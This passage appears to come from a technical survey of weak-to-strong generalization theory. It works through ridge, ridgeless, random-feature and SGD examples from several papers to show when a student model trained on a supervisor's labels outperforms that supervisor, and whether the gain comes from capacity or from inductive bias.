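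In simulations with a supervisor of dimension 200, a student of dimension 100 and σ² = 0.01, the errors matched the formulas over 40 runs. With an overlap of 10, the student outperformed both its supervisor and direct training, given a moderate number of true labels and enough inputs. With an overlap of 90, it outperformed its supervisor but not direct training. With σ² = 0.0004, the student sometimes did worse than its supervisor.

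These simulations confirm the variance formulas, but their target is almost zero. Its coefficients come from a random vector of length 1 in 20,000 dimensions, and only 300 of those dimensions affect the target. Its mean square is therefore about 0.0003. With 1,000 true labels, the supervisor's variance would be 0.0025, eight times the error of always predicting zero. The approximation errors are small mainly because the target itself is small. With an overlap of 10, the supervisor lacks the 90 strongest directions, which contain about four fifths of the target.

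### Which errors can the student represent?

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study supervisors whose errors come from missing or imperfect features. They assume that each model has enough data to estimate its main features reliably, so noise in the true labels matters much less than in Dong and colleagues' analysis.

Let y be the list of true labels for the student's inputs. For each model, a matrix P turns any list of labels into the closest list that the model's main features can produce, with some shrinkage from the penalty. The supervisor can produce P_t·y, so its errors are approximately (I − P_t)·y. The student learns only the part of these errors that its own features can represent, which is

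P_s·(I − P_t)·y

Xue and colleagues prove that the mean square of this list approximately equals the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling, which is the student model trained on true labels instead.

They illustrate the result with a target y of variance 1. The supervisor's main feature mixes the target with an unrelated variable z, also of variance 1:

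√0.6·y + √0.4·z

The best coefficient on this feature is √0.6, which gives the prediction 0.6y + 0.49z. The supervisor underestimates y by 40%, which adds 0.16 to its error, and includes some of z, which adds 0.24, for a total error of 0.40.

The student's main feature is y itself, so the student learns the underestimate but cannot represent z. Its error is 0.16, the square of the supervisor's error, as in the earlier example of a student whose only feature is the target.

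The student in this example also has very many extra features, each with a tiny variance and unrelated to y. It uses them to fit the supervisor's labels almost perfectly, including the part that comes from z. But each extra coefficient fits a pattern specific to the training inputs, and together these coefficients have almost no effect on new inputs. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. The student therefore gains without a substantial penalty or early stopping. The earlier copying proof doesn't apply because the student has far fewer training inputs than features.

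The expression P_s·(I − P_t)·y measures the harm done by the supervisor's labels, not the gain. It can be zero even when the student's features are useless for the target, because the student would learn nothing from true labels either. Predicting a gain therefore also requires the ceiling's error. Xue and colleagues show that, with a small penalty and well-behaved features, the student's error is approximately the ceiling's error plus the mean square of this expression. The student gains if that sum is below the supervisor's error. This result agrees with Li and Cai's formula for the gain of a student with no penalty.

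### Learning from labels that look random

In classification, *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* proves that a student can approach perfect accuracy while its supervisor's accuracy approaches that of random guessing.

The correct answer to each yes-or-no question is the sign of one hidden feature. Both models have this feature and many others. In each model, a small group of features, including the hidden one, has high variance, and the rest have a variance of about 1. The student's features include all of the supervisor's, up to scaling, so the student could imitate its supervisor perfectly. The main difference is that the high-variance group stands out much more in the student's map. Both models are ridgeless and fit their training labels exactly.

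For one choice of parameters that the theorem covers, let the supervisor have n true labels:

| | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | n² | n³ |
| Features in the high-variance group | √n | √n |
| Their variance | n^0.2 | n^1.5 |

With n = 100, the variance of the group would be about 2.5 for the supervisor and 1,000 for the student. As n grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%. If the number of labels the supervisor gives the student grows more slowly than n^1.3, the student's accuracy also approaches 50%. If that number grows faster than n^1.3 but more slowly than n^1.5, the student's accuracy approaches 100%. The theorem does not cover growth faster than n^1.5.

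The proof tracks how much of the hidden feature remains in each model's prediction. Let R be the typical size of the hidden feature's contribution divided by the typical size of everything else. The accuracy is then

1/2 + arctan(R)/π

which is 75% for R = 1 and 97% for R = 10. The supervisor's prediction contains a little of the hidden feature, along with a much larger total contribution from thousands of irrelevant ones. When the student fits the resulting labels with the smallest possible coefficients, it relies mostly on features with a high variance, since these need smaller coefficients to produce the same prediction. This raises the hidden feature's share. With enough labels, R grows without bound even though the supervisor's R goes to zero.

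If the two models have the same features, no number of labels in the theorem's range gives this result. A model that fails with n true labels can't improve by training on its own predictions. The student's features matter more than its ability to learn from few examples. For some parameters, a student trained on its supervisor's labels succeeds even though it would have guessed randomly if trained on the n true labels.

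Simulations with n = 50 matched the direction of the theory's predictions. In a setting where the theorem predicts success, the student's accuracy rose as it received more labels, while the supervisor stayed close to guessing. The student's accuracy did not jump suddenly to 100%, but the theorem predicts that jump only in the limit. The result also relies on the hidden feature being one of the independent directions of the student's feature map. If the true answer depended on a mixture of strong and weak directions, the student should instead move between two intermediate levels of accuracy, according to the paper.

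### When does a different feature map hurt?

A feature map can make the supervisor's errors easier to learn. Take the earlier supervisor that predicts 0.9x₁ + 3x₂ for the target x₁, where x₂ has a variance of only 0.01. Its error is 0.1. An early-stopped student gains because it learns x₁ long before x₂, but its map can change this by rescaling x₂:

| Scale of x₂ in the student's map | Lowest student error |
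|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.100 (a copy) |
| 100 | 0.100 (a copy) |

At a scale of 10, both features have variance 1 and the gain disappears, as before. At a scale of 100, the student learns the supervisor's error first and performs worse than the supervisor at every stopping time before convergence. The student's capacity is the same at every nonzero scale.

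The same can happen in classification. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* suggests a case in which the supervisor relies mostly on a wrong direction that has low variance in the supervisor's features but intermediate variance in the student's. The paper predicts but does not prove that, given enough labels, the student will then learn to imitate its supervisor.

A student can also lose because its features fit the target poorly, even if they share none of the supervisor's errors. In Xue and colleagues' example, replace the student's perfect feature with

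√κ·y + √(1 − κ)·w

where w is unrelated to both y and z, and κ is the share of the target's variance that the feature can explain. The student's error is then 1 − 0.84κ. To bring this below the supervisor's 0.40, κ must be above 0.71. The supervisor's own feature explains 60% of the target. A student whose feature is equally good but has independent noise has an error of 0.50, so it does worse than its supervisor.

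More generally, if the supervisor's feature explains a share η of the target's variance, the student's must explain more than 1/(2 − η) to produce a gain, which is greater than η whenever η is below 1. The student's feature must clear this higher bar because the student inherits the supervisor's underestimate of the target and adds the imperfections of its own feature. In this example, the student therefore needs a better feature as well as different errors.

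Even with an excellent feature map, a student cannot learn a part of the target that is absent from the supervisor's predictions. Wu and colleagues call such gaps in the supervisor's features "blind spots", and their formula for the student's error includes a separate term for them. In the earlier example, the target is 2x₁ + x₂ and the supervisor uses only x₁. Even a student with both features learns a coefficient of zero on x₂, so its error is at least 1.

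## Is a deliberate difference necessary?

In most of the examples so far, the student had a penalty, stopping time or feature map that suited the task better than the supervisor's. Zeinalpour and Najafi removed all of these differences, and their student can still outperform its supervisor. Neither model has a penalty, and only their data differ. The supervisor fits n_t noisy true labels, and the student fits the supervisor's predictions on n_s fresh inputs. Both n_t and n_s are smaller than the number of dimensions, d.

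### What a student loses when it has few inputs

If a student has fewer inputs than dimensions, many sets of coefficients fit its labels exactly, and a ridgeless student takes the one with the smallest norm. The supervisor's coefficients have two parts, one in the span of the student's inputs and one perpendicular to all of them. The student keeps the first part exactly and sets the second to zero, because it has no data on it. It therefore projects the supervisor's coefficients onto the n_s-dimensional space that its inputs span.

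For example, suppose the supervisor's coefficients are 1 and 1, and the student has the single training input (2, 1). The label is 3, and the coefficients with the smallest Euclidean norm that produce it are 1.2 and 0.6. The second coefficient shrinks, as it would under a ridge penalty, but the first grows because the fit assigns part of the second coordinate's effect to the first.

On average, the student keeps a share between 0 and 1 of the supervisor's coefficient in each direction. The share is larger in directions with higher variance, and the shares add up to n_s. When d is large, the average share in direction k is approximately

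e_k/(e_k + τ)

This is the filter of a ridge student with plentiful inputs and a penalty of τ. The requirement that the shares add up to n_s determines τ, so nobody chooses it. Fewer inputs mean a larger τ. However, unlike a ridge penalty with plentiful data, a shortage of data also causes the kind of misattribution in the example.

### Isotropic inputs

The ridge formula implies that, with isotropic inputs, an unpenalized student with fewer inputs than dimensions outperforms its supervisor only if the supervisor is worse than always predicting zero. This is because the projection treats all directions alike on average, so it cannot separate signal from noise. It keeps the same average share, n_s/d, of the supervisor's mean squared prediction and of the average product of the supervisor's prediction and the target.

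Suppose the target has norm 1, the label noise has variance 1, and the supervisor has half as many labels as dimensions. The supervisor's error is 1.5. A student with the same number of inputs has an error of 1.25, which is lower but still worse than predicting zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi write that a gain cannot occur with isotropic inputs unless there is a ridge penalty. Supervisors like this one are exceptions, but they have little practical value because their students never do better than predicting zero.

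### Why an uneven spectrum helps

The gain therefore depends on some directions having more variance than others. Zeinalpour and Najafi give the k-th direction variance k^(−α) and draw every true coefficient independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's number of labels grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d. When d is large, the supervisor learns almost all of the target, but label noise leaves it with an error V that doesn't shrink to zero as d grows. With half as many labels as dimensions and α = 1.8, V is about 1.8 times the noise variance σ².

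If the student has many inputs but far fewer than d, Zeinalpour and Najafi's formulas reduce to

student's error ≈ c/n_s^(α−1) + (α − 1)·V

where c depends only on α and is about 2.8 for α = 1.8. The first term is the part of the target that the student misses. It shrinks as the student gets more inputs.

The second term comes from the supervisor's noise. The supervisor's errors spread over roughly n_t directions, and the student can learn only the strongest few of these. The rest act like random label noise with variance V for the student. A ridgeless regression fits this noise too, which adds (α − 1)·V to its error. With α = 1.8, the student replaces an error of V with one of 0.8V, a 20% reduction before counting the signal the student loses. With α = 2.2, the student's error from this term is 1.2V, so it does worse than the supervisor.

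This explains why α = 2 is a dividing line in their results, which also cover students whose number of inputs is a sizeable fraction of d:

- For α up to 2, the student gains in the limit of large d whenever n_s is a fixed fraction of d below 1.
- For α between 2 and about 2.41, it gains only if n_s exceeds a critical fraction of d.
- With enough label noise, the student may also gain with very few inputs. The improving values of n_s can then form two separate intervals.

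They tested these predictions in simulations with 400 dimensions, 200 true labels and 1,000 trials per setting. In the table below, the supervisor's error comes from the formulas, and the last column comes from the simulations.

| α | σ² | Supervisor's error | Error of predicting zero | Student gains with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.87 | 18 to 399 inputs |
| 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.87 | 1 to 399 inputs |
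| 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 39 to 399 inputs |
| 2.2 | 2 | 4.1 | 1.49 | 1 or 2 inputs, or 30 to 399 |

The supervisors with σ² = 2 are worse than always predicting zero. A student with only one or two inputs has so little data that it predicts values close to zero, which is enough to outperform them. The gains with σ² = 0.5 are more interesting because those supervisors have learned something useful.

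The simulated thresholds were close to those calculated for 400 dimensions, which were about 15 inputs for α = 1.8 and 34 for α = 2.2 with σ² = 0.5. The simpler formula above is less accurate at this size and gives about 31 for the first threshold. The results for a fixed number of student inputs also depend on the unproven assumption that formulas derived for n_s proportional to d still hold when n_s stays fixed.

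### Equal amounts of data

A student can gain with as many examples as its supervisor. The theorem for α up to 2 covers every fixed fraction n_s/d below 1, including n_s/d = n_t/d. In the simulations, 200 student inputs were also enough for a gain with α = 2.2.

For σ² = 0.5 and α = 1.8, the formulas give an error of 0.75 for a student with 200 inputs and 0.91 for its supervisor. For α = 2.2, the errors are 0.88 and 1.02. Equal amounts of data aren't optimal, since halving the student's inputs to 100 at α = 1.8 lowers its error further, to 0.70.

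When n_s equals n_t, the implicit penalty τ is the same for both models. The student still gains because it applies this penalty to coefficients that the supervisor has already shrunk, much as a student can gain from an explicit ridge penalty equal to its supervisor's.

### Students limited by data or by features

Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied the random-feature model of Medvedev and colleagues, which has strong and weak inputs and no label noise. In their version, the student trains to convergence instead of stopping early, but its inputs and units are limited.

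In one simulation, there were 400 dimensions, 20 of them strong, and the supervisor had 16 random units. The formulas predict these gains:

| What stays fixed | What varies | Student gains with |
|---|---|---|
| 320 student units | Student's inputs | 45 to 143, or more than 649 |
| 200 student inputs | Student's units | 26 to 94, or more than 430 |

If the student has more than 400 units and more than 400 inputs, it copies its supervisor. Otherwise, the scarcer of the two limits what the student can learn, and so how much of the supervisor's error it filters out. Zeinalpour and Najafi call this limit the active bottleneck. With 320 units and fewer than 320 inputs, data are the bottleneck, and the student needs an intermediate number of inputs. With more than 320 inputs, the units are the bottleneck, and additional inputs only reduce the error in estimating the units' coefficients.

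Between the two improving ranges, the student does worse than its supervisor. When the numbers of inputs and units are nearly equal, a ridgeless fit is extremely sensitive to any part of the labels that its features can't represent, and the student's error rises sharply. The simulations matched the formulas closely except around this point. Another set of simulations, with 80 strong inputs, 64 supervisor units and 320 student units, had no improving range with few inputs. The formulas predicted gains above 686 inputs, and the simulations showed them above about 761.

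A student with fewer inputs or units than there are strong inputs always performs worse than its supervisor, because it can't recover enough of the target. Zeinalpour and Najafi confirmed this in another simulation.

These gains come only from reducing the error due to the weak inputs. The supervisor has 16 units for 20 strong inputs, so its error is on average at least a fifth of the target's mean square. The student also has its own random features, and the formulas allow a gain only if it has more of them than its supervisor. This example shows that neither early stopping nor a penalty is necessary, but the two models still differ in their features.

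### Logistic regression with equal capacity

Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* that students commonly outperform their supervisors in logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of inputs. PulseAugur's *Linear models exhibit weak-to-strong generalization, challenging prior theory* reports that the student doesn't need more capacity than its supervisor and that the result holds under specific data distributions. "Nearly inevitable" therefore doesn't mean that every dataset produces a gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi attribute the result to finite training time, since it relies on stopping before convergence.

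A single step of gradient descent illustrates how finite training time can help. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and the student's coefficients start at zero. After one step on plentiful data, each of the student's coefficients is proportional to the supervisor's corresponding coefficient multiplied by the variance of that input.

Let x₁ have variance 1 and x₂ have variance 0.1, and let the correct answer be the sign of x₁. A supervisor with coefficients 1 and 3 is right 76% of the time. After one training step, the student's coefficients are in the ratio 1 to 0.3, and its accuracy is 97%. If the student trains to convergence, its accuracy falls to the supervisor's 76%.

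As in the earlier regression example, the gain depends on the target using the high-variance input. If the correct answer is the sign of x₂, the supervisor is 74% accurate and the student is only 53% accurate after one step.

A student that starts from pretrained coefficients has another way to gain. Geng, Hansen and Li describe a student that can surpass its supervisor and also improve on its own earlier capabilities. For squared error, one can calculate how often to expect such an improvement. Let the student's initial error be A and the supervisor's B, and suppose the two models' errors are uncorrelated. If training moves the student's predictions a fraction s of the way towards the supervisor's, the student's error becomes

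(1 − s)²·A + s²·B

The student's error falls at first for any positive A, however large B is. With A = 0.2 and B = 0.3, it reaches 0.12 at s = 0.4, so the student has improved by learning from a model that was worse than itself. If training continues to s = 1, the student's error rises to 0.3.

Correlated errors make this harder. The first small step helps only if the average product of the two models' errors is below A. If B is four times A, the correlation between the errors must be below 0.5. If A and B are equal, any correlation below 1 is enough. Improvement is therefore normal when two models of similar quality make different mistakes, provided training stops in time.

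### Comparing the student with true labels instead

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, also study ridgeless students with limited data. However, they compare a student trained on a supervisor's labels with the same student trained on true labels for the same number of inputs, rather than with the supervisor itself.

The paper calculates the best supervisor for a given student. This is the true function if the student has more inputs than dimensions or if the inputs are isotropic. In all other cases, a supervisor whose coefficients differ from those of the true function produces a better student.

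A ridgeless student with few inputs shrinks even the strong coefficients, so a supervisor can compensate by making them larger than their true values. In weak directions, the student learns little and most of the signal acts as noise, so the best supervisor shrinks the coefficients there.

For a student with 200 inputs, a very large number of features and variances of k^(−2), the formulas give a dividing line at about feature 127. The best supervisor enlarges the coefficients before this point and shrinks those after it. If a supervisor can only keep or delete features, it should keep about the first 198, with their true coefficients, and delete the rest. This supervisor produces a better student than the true function does, even though the supervisor is weaker.

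That student still does worse than its supervisor. The supervisor is already exact on the features it keeps, so the student only adds error there by shrinking those coefficients and making errors of its own. The supervisor's labels also provide no information about the deleted features. The student's error, by Ildiz and colleagues' formula, is the supervisor's error plus terms that are never negative. A student can therefore outperform one trained on true labels and still have a negative gain.

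Ildiz and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They fine-tuned a pretrained network, ResNet-50, on labels from three small convolutional networks. The student outperformed its supervisor in every case, but it never outperformed a copy trained on true labels. They attribute this to the small networks not selecting features in line with the theory.

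They also show that when the variances and the target follow power laws, even the best possible supervisor gives the student the same error exponent as true labels would. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* contrasts this with its own results for ridge students, but those students improve on their supervisor's exponent, not on the one they would have with true labels.

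### Is limited data a form of regularization?

Zeinalpour and Najafi's results could be read as refuting the explanation that a student gains because its regularization differs from its supervisor's. Moniri and Hassani describe such a student as compensating for an under-regularized supervisor, but neither of Zeinalpour and Najafi's models has any explicit regularization. The explanation could still hold if limited data and short training times count as regularization, because the two models would then differ even though nobody gave them different settings.

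The student with 200 inputs outperforms its supervisor even though both models have the same features, rule and amount of data, so gains do not require unequal regularization. Regularization still matters, however, because the gain depends on how well the supervisor is regularized.

In Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model, the student gains only by removing label noise. If the noise variance is zero, their formula for the gain contains only the loss of signal. With noise, a supervisor without a penalty is under-regularized. Since the true coefficients each have variance 1, the best ridge penalty is σ²/n_t, or 0.0025 for σ² = 0.5 and 200 labels. Adding ridge penalties to the calculation for α = 1.8 and 400 dimensions gives:

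| Model | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Ridgeless supervisor with 200 true labels | 0.91 |
| Its ridgeless student with 200 inputs | 0.75 |
| Its best ridge student with unlimited inputs | 0.18 |
| Tuned ridge supervisor with 200 true labels | 0.12 |

If the true coefficients are normally distributed, the tuned supervisor's prediction is the posterior mean, which no student can outperform. The ridgeless student can improve on its own supervisor because that supervisor fits so much noise.

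The best explanation of this model is therefore that the supervisor shrinks its coefficients too little for the noise in its labels, so a second round of shrinkage helps. The second round doesn't have to be stronger than the first, and a shortage of data can provide it. But a shortage of data helps much less than a well-chosen penalty. In the example with equal data, it removes about a sixth of the supervisor's error, while a well-chosen penalty with unlimited inputs removes about four fifths.

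The account also predicts that giving the student too many labels will eliminate the gain, which happens in the linear model once n_s reaches d. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite similar evidence from an earlier study of distillation in language models. It found that adding supervisor-labeled examples eventually drives the gain towards zero, even when the two models differ greatly in capacity.

This account fits a pretrained student less well. Pretraining gives the student outside information about the target, so its inductive bias differs from its supervisor's even if their capacity is equal. Because its errors also differ, it can improve on the supervisor even if the supervisor has the best possible penalty.

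The posterior-mean proof also doesn't cover ridge supervisors when the target's coefficients are larger in the high-variance directions. A student with the same features, no pretraining and no penalty might therefore still outperform a tuned supervisor there. Simulating such a pair would test more strictly whether gains require an under-regularized supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi's simulations don't test this, because their supervisors are all ridgeless and, in the model with label noise, their targets' coefficients all have equal average strength.

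## Is a strong student one with more capacity or one with a different inductive bias?

A student can outperform a supervisor that has the same features, training rule and amount of data. "Weak-to-strong" is a misleading name for such gains, because neither model is stronger in any obvious sense. Papers on the subject also differ on what makes a model strong.

### Competing definitions

Burns and colleagues treat a model as stronger if it does better when trained on true labels, which is what their strong ceiling measures. In work on random features, strength usually means width. Medvedev and colleagues give the student many more units than its supervisor, and Oliveira and Paquette use the same definition. Dong and colleagues call a model stronger if it represents the task more accurately and concisely, so their strong student has a lower approximation error and usually a lower intrinsic dimension.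 In Moniri and Hassani's work, a student can have an advantage because its pretrained features align with the target, even if it has no more features than its supervisor.

These definitions can rank the same two models differently, as three earlier examples show:

| Student | Stronger by width? | Stronger by intrinsic dimension? | Error of supervisor → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 features, 10 of them shared with a supervisor that has 100 | No | Yes | 0.111σ² → 0.012σ² |
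| 300 features, including all 100 of the supervisor's | Yes | No | 0.111σ² → 0.111σ² |
| The supervisor's 500 features, stretched along a direction close to the target | Equal | Equal | 0.236 → 0.089 |

Judging by width, only the student with 300 features should gain, but it is the only one that doesn't. Intrinsic dimension is a better predictor, but it can't explain the gain from stretching.

Dong and colleagues object to treating capacity as an "absolute notion", measured only against the task. A student with more capacity has an obvious advantage when its supervisor fails because it can't represent the target. But in experiments by Burns and colleagues, students also outperformed their supervisors on easier tasks, where the supervisors had enough capacity to do well. Dong and colleagues therefore also consider the overlap between the student's and supervisor's feature maps, which depends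 on both models. A student with 20 features has the same capacity whatever its supervisor, but its variance is twice as high when the overlap is 20 as when it is 10.

### When the student has no higher ceiling

If the supervisor's error equals the ceiling's, the performance gap recovered (PGR) has a denominator of zero and is undefined, even if the student outperforms the supervisor.

In the earlier ridge example, with isotropic inputs, σ² = 1 and two true labels per dimension, a supervisor with λ_t = 0.1 has an error of 0.604. A student with the same penalty and plentiful inputs has an error of 0.532, an improvement of 0.072. If the ceiling model has the same features and penalty and gets as many true labels as the supervisor did, its average error is also 0.604. PGR is then undefined, because it divides the student's improvement by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, which is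 zero.

A student with λ_s = 0.05 has an error of 0.734 when trained on that many true labels, so it is the weaker model by the definition of Burns and colleagues. But it outperforms its supervisor when trained on the supervisor's predictions, with an error of 0.563. Its PGR is about −0.3, even though a negative PGR normally means that the student did worse than its supervisor.

The result also depends on how many true labels the ceiling model gets. Dong and colleagues train it on the supervisor's labeled examples plus all the student's inputs with their true labels. In their setting, with 1,000 supervisor examples and 2,000 student inputs, a student with the same 100 features as the supervisor has a ceiling variance of 0.033σ², compared with 0.111σ² for the supervisor. This student counts as stronger only because its ceiling model received three times as many labels.

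Medvedev and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the gain by the supervisor's whole error. Unlike the PGR, the resulting ratio measures the fraction of the supervisor's error that the student removes. It can't exceed the PGR as long as the ceiling's error is below the supervisor's.

### Transfer by stochastic gradient descent

Wu and colleagues ask what makes a model strong. They answer it using a linear model in which both the supervisor and the student train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the coefficients after each example.

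The supervisor starts with all its coefficients at zero and uses each of N examples with noisy true labels once. Its step size halves every N/log₂N examples, or about every 102 when N is 1,024. The student then starts at zero and goes through n fresh inputs in the same way, using the supervisor's predictions as labels and its own initial step size. Doubling n while keeping the initial step size the same therefore gives the student twice as many examples and almost twice the training time.

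At the end of training, the student has learned its k highest-variance directions and very little of the rest. In each remaining direction, it has learned at most a fraction δ of the supervisor's coefficient. The paper's main theorem bounds the student's error by a sum of three terms.

The propagated supervisor error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student copies. The student copies all of the error in the k learned directions and at most a fraction 4δ² of it in the others, or 4% when δ = 0.1.

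The student's optimization error comes from the random order and limited number of its inputs. More inputs can reduce this error towards zero, as long as the student also lowers its step size so that it doesn't start learning more directions.

The alignment bias is the part of the target that the student misses. Some of it lies in directions the student doesn't learn. The rest comes from the supervisor's blind spots, described earlier.

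For weak-to-strong generalization, Wu and colleagues assume that both feature maps can express any function in the setting, which rules out blind spots. They also assume that the target uses only the first k† directions of each map, and they call k† the task's intrinsic dimension. This dimension depends on the target, unlike the intrinsic dimension of Dong and colleagues, which counts all the directions in a feature map.

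Their Theorem 4 guarantees that the student outperforms its supervisor once n exceeds some threshold. Both models have the same error in the learned directions, and the student has less error in the others whenever δ is below 1/2. For the guarantee to hold at every larger n, the step size must shrink as n grows, since otherwise the student would eventually copy its supervisor. The proof describes the student as intentionally "weaker" than the supervisor because it trains for fewer steps or stops early.

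### How compactly do the features represent the task?

Theorem 5 estimates the size of the gain. Suppose the k-th direction has variance k^(−α_T) in the supervisor's features and k^(−α_S) in the student's. A smaller α means that variance declines more slowly, which Wu and colleagues treat as higher capacity. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the supervisor learns N^(1/α_T) directions and has an error of N^(1/α_T − 1). The error of a student that learns k directions is about

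k/N + (k†/k)^(2α_S) · N^(1/α_T − 1)

The first term is the noise that the student copies in the directions it learns, and it grows with k. The second is the remainder of the supervisor's noise, which the student suppresses more strongly as k grows. The best compromise is

k = (k†)^a · (N^(1/α_T))^(1−a), with a = 2α_S/(2α_S + 1)

This is a weighted geometric average of the number of directions the task needs and the number the supervisor learned. The student's error is then of order k/N.

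With a million true labels and α_T = 2, the supervisor learns 1,000 directions and has an error of 0.001. The formula gives these errors for its students:

| Student's α_S | Task needs 10 directions | Task needs 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (highest capacity) | 0.000037 | 0.00019 |
| 2 (same as the supervisor) | 0.000025 | 0.00016 |
| 4 (lowest capacity) | 0.000017 | 0.00013 |

The middle row is the paper's self-distillation corollary. Both models have identical spectra, but the student's error is far lower, by a factor that grows as N^(2/(2α_T + 1)), or N^0.4 here. The student trains on fresh inputs, unlike in the version of self-distillation that Mobahi and colleagues studied. If the task needs 10 directions, the student stops after learning about 25, while the supervisor learns 1,000.

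This gain depends on the supervisor having trained too long for its task. According to the paper's bound for direct training, a supervisor that used a smaller step size and learned only the first 25 directions would also have an error of about 0.000025.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a strong student has features that compress the task into few dimensions, and that high capacity alone is not enough. The table supports this, since reducing k† from 100 to 10 lowers the error much more than any change in α_S. In their synthetic tests, the inputs had 100 dimensions and each task needed between 1 and 50 of them. Students did best partway through training, and stopping early helped most when the task needed few dimensions.

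The formula also implies, though the paper doesn't emphasize it, that a student with lower capacity gains more when the task needs fewer directions than the supervisor learned. Yet Wu and colleagues attribute the denoising to the student's "excess capacity", and they list high rank and slow decay as signs of a strong model alongside low intrinsic dimension. The rank and decay criteria come from their theorems on ordinary distillation, in which a more capable model teaches a less capable one. With a million true labels, a model with α = 2 learns about 1,000 directions and one with α = 4 only about 32, so the second is at a disadvantage if the task needs hundreds. A model can therefore learn well from true labels for reasons that don't help it filter a supervisor's errors.

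### Changing one thing at a time

We can separate the effects of capacity and inductive bias by changing the student's bias while keeping its capacity fixed. The earlier supervisor has coefficients of 1 and 1 on two features with variances of 1 and 0.1. The target's coefficients are 1 and 0, so the supervisor's error is 0.1. Every student below has the same two features, up to scale, so they can all express exactly the same functions.

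| What varies | A good choice | A bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty | 0.033 (λ_s = 0.1) | 0.251 (λ_s = 1) |
| Training time | 0.016 (t = 5) | 0.136 (t = 1) |
| Scale of the second feature, with λ_s = 0.1 | 0.009 (one third) | 0.106 (tenfold) |

Each change alone can turn a gain into a loss.

The opposite comparison increases the student's capacity while training it to copy its supervisor. By the copying proof, extra features make no difference once the student has enough inputs, and its error stays at 0.1. The same holds for the random-feature students of Zeinalpour and Najafi. With 400 dimensions and more than 400 inputs, neither a student with 500 units nor one with 50,000 improves on its supervisor.

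A student can outperform its supervisor even with far less capacity. In the earlier example of error exponents, the supervisor had a million labels and fitted 10,000 directions, most of them noise. The conditions in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* imply that the student in this example needs only about 100 random features to reach the best possible exponent, while the supervisor must have at least 10,000. The paper also proves that a student can improve on its supervisor's exponent only if it learns fewer directions than the supervisor, which the paper calls "richer" in such cases.

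### The case for capacity

Medvedev and colleagues make the best case for capacity. They conclude that a student can outperform its supervisor just by being bigger, without pretraining or a more specialized inductive bias. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) accepts that gains are possible "through architectural capacity alone", but argues that pretraining is what makes them reliable in practice.

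The earlier example of a supervisor with a single unit shows what the extra units do. The target there is x₁, and most of the supervisor's error of 0.1 comes from the low-variance input x₂. These are the errors of two students:

| Student | Best stopping time | Trained to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's single unit | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Very many random units | 0.011 | 0.100 |

The student with one unit can only scale the supervisor's prediction up or down, so stopping early doesn't help it. A student needs both width and early stopping to outperform its supervisor, and Medvedev and colleagues call early stopping "essential" in their setting.

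Width helps because it changes the student's kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are under the student's features and so determines which functions the student learns first. Each random unit mixes x₁ and x₂, but over very many units the positive and negative mixtures cancel, leaving x₁ and x₂ as separate directions with their own variances. Early stopping can then keep one direction and drop the other.

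But a linear model with just the two features x₁ and x₂ has the same kernel as the infinitely wide network, up to scale, so it learns the same functions and reaches the same error of 0.011. The advantage comes from separating the two inputs, and width is only one way to do this.

A similar substitution works for ReLU networks. With 32 input dimensions and a quadratic target, the theorem requires a supervisor with at least on the order of a million units. A student with only the 560 harmonics of degree 2 or less as features could train to convergence and still remove all of the supervisor's error in higher degrees.

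Zeinalpour and Najafi's more recent results give some support for capacity. In their example with 400 dimensions and 200 student inputs, the formulas predict that a student with 300 units will do worse than its supervisor and one with 500 will do better. The two students differ only in their number of units, and neither uses a penalty or early stopping. The extra units make the fit more stable, while the shortage of inputs filters out the supervisor's errors.

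A student needs enough capacity to represent what its supervisor got right, because no choice of penalty or training time can make it learn a part of the target that its features can't express.

### Objections to the inductive-bias account

"Inductive bias" covers features, penalties, starting points and training times, so one could attribute almost any gain to it after the fact. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a related objection to explanations of why large models generalize well, arguing that identifying an implicit bias towards simple models doesn't explain why that bias is good for generalization. Similarly, saying that a student gained because it had a better bias explains little.

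For linear models, this objection has a good answer. With plentiful inputs, the student's bias reduces to its starting point and its spectral filter, a list of numbers that one can write down before training. Given the supervisor and the target, the overshoot condition then makes a falsifiable prediction about where a student that starts from zero will gain or lose. A deep network that learns new features has no comparably simple list, so the objection is stronger there.

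A harder problem is that some students outperform their supervisors without any difference in inductive bias. When λ_s = λ_t = 0.1 in the isotropic example, both models have the same features, penalty and starting point. The same is true of Zeinalpour and Najafi's ridgeless students and supervisors. One could count the supervisor's noisy labels or the random choice of inputs as part of the bias, but then the term would cover any difference between student and supervisor.

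A difference in bias isn't enough either, because it has to suit the supervisor's errors. The student with λ_s = 0.1 gains 0.072 from a supervisor with λ_t = 0.1, but the same student loses about 0.005 when the supervisor has the tuned penalty of 0.5. Its strength therefore can't be a property of the student alone. In linear models, a student's strength is best understood as how well its filter, which can be the same as the supervisor's, matches a particular supervisor's errors on a particular task.

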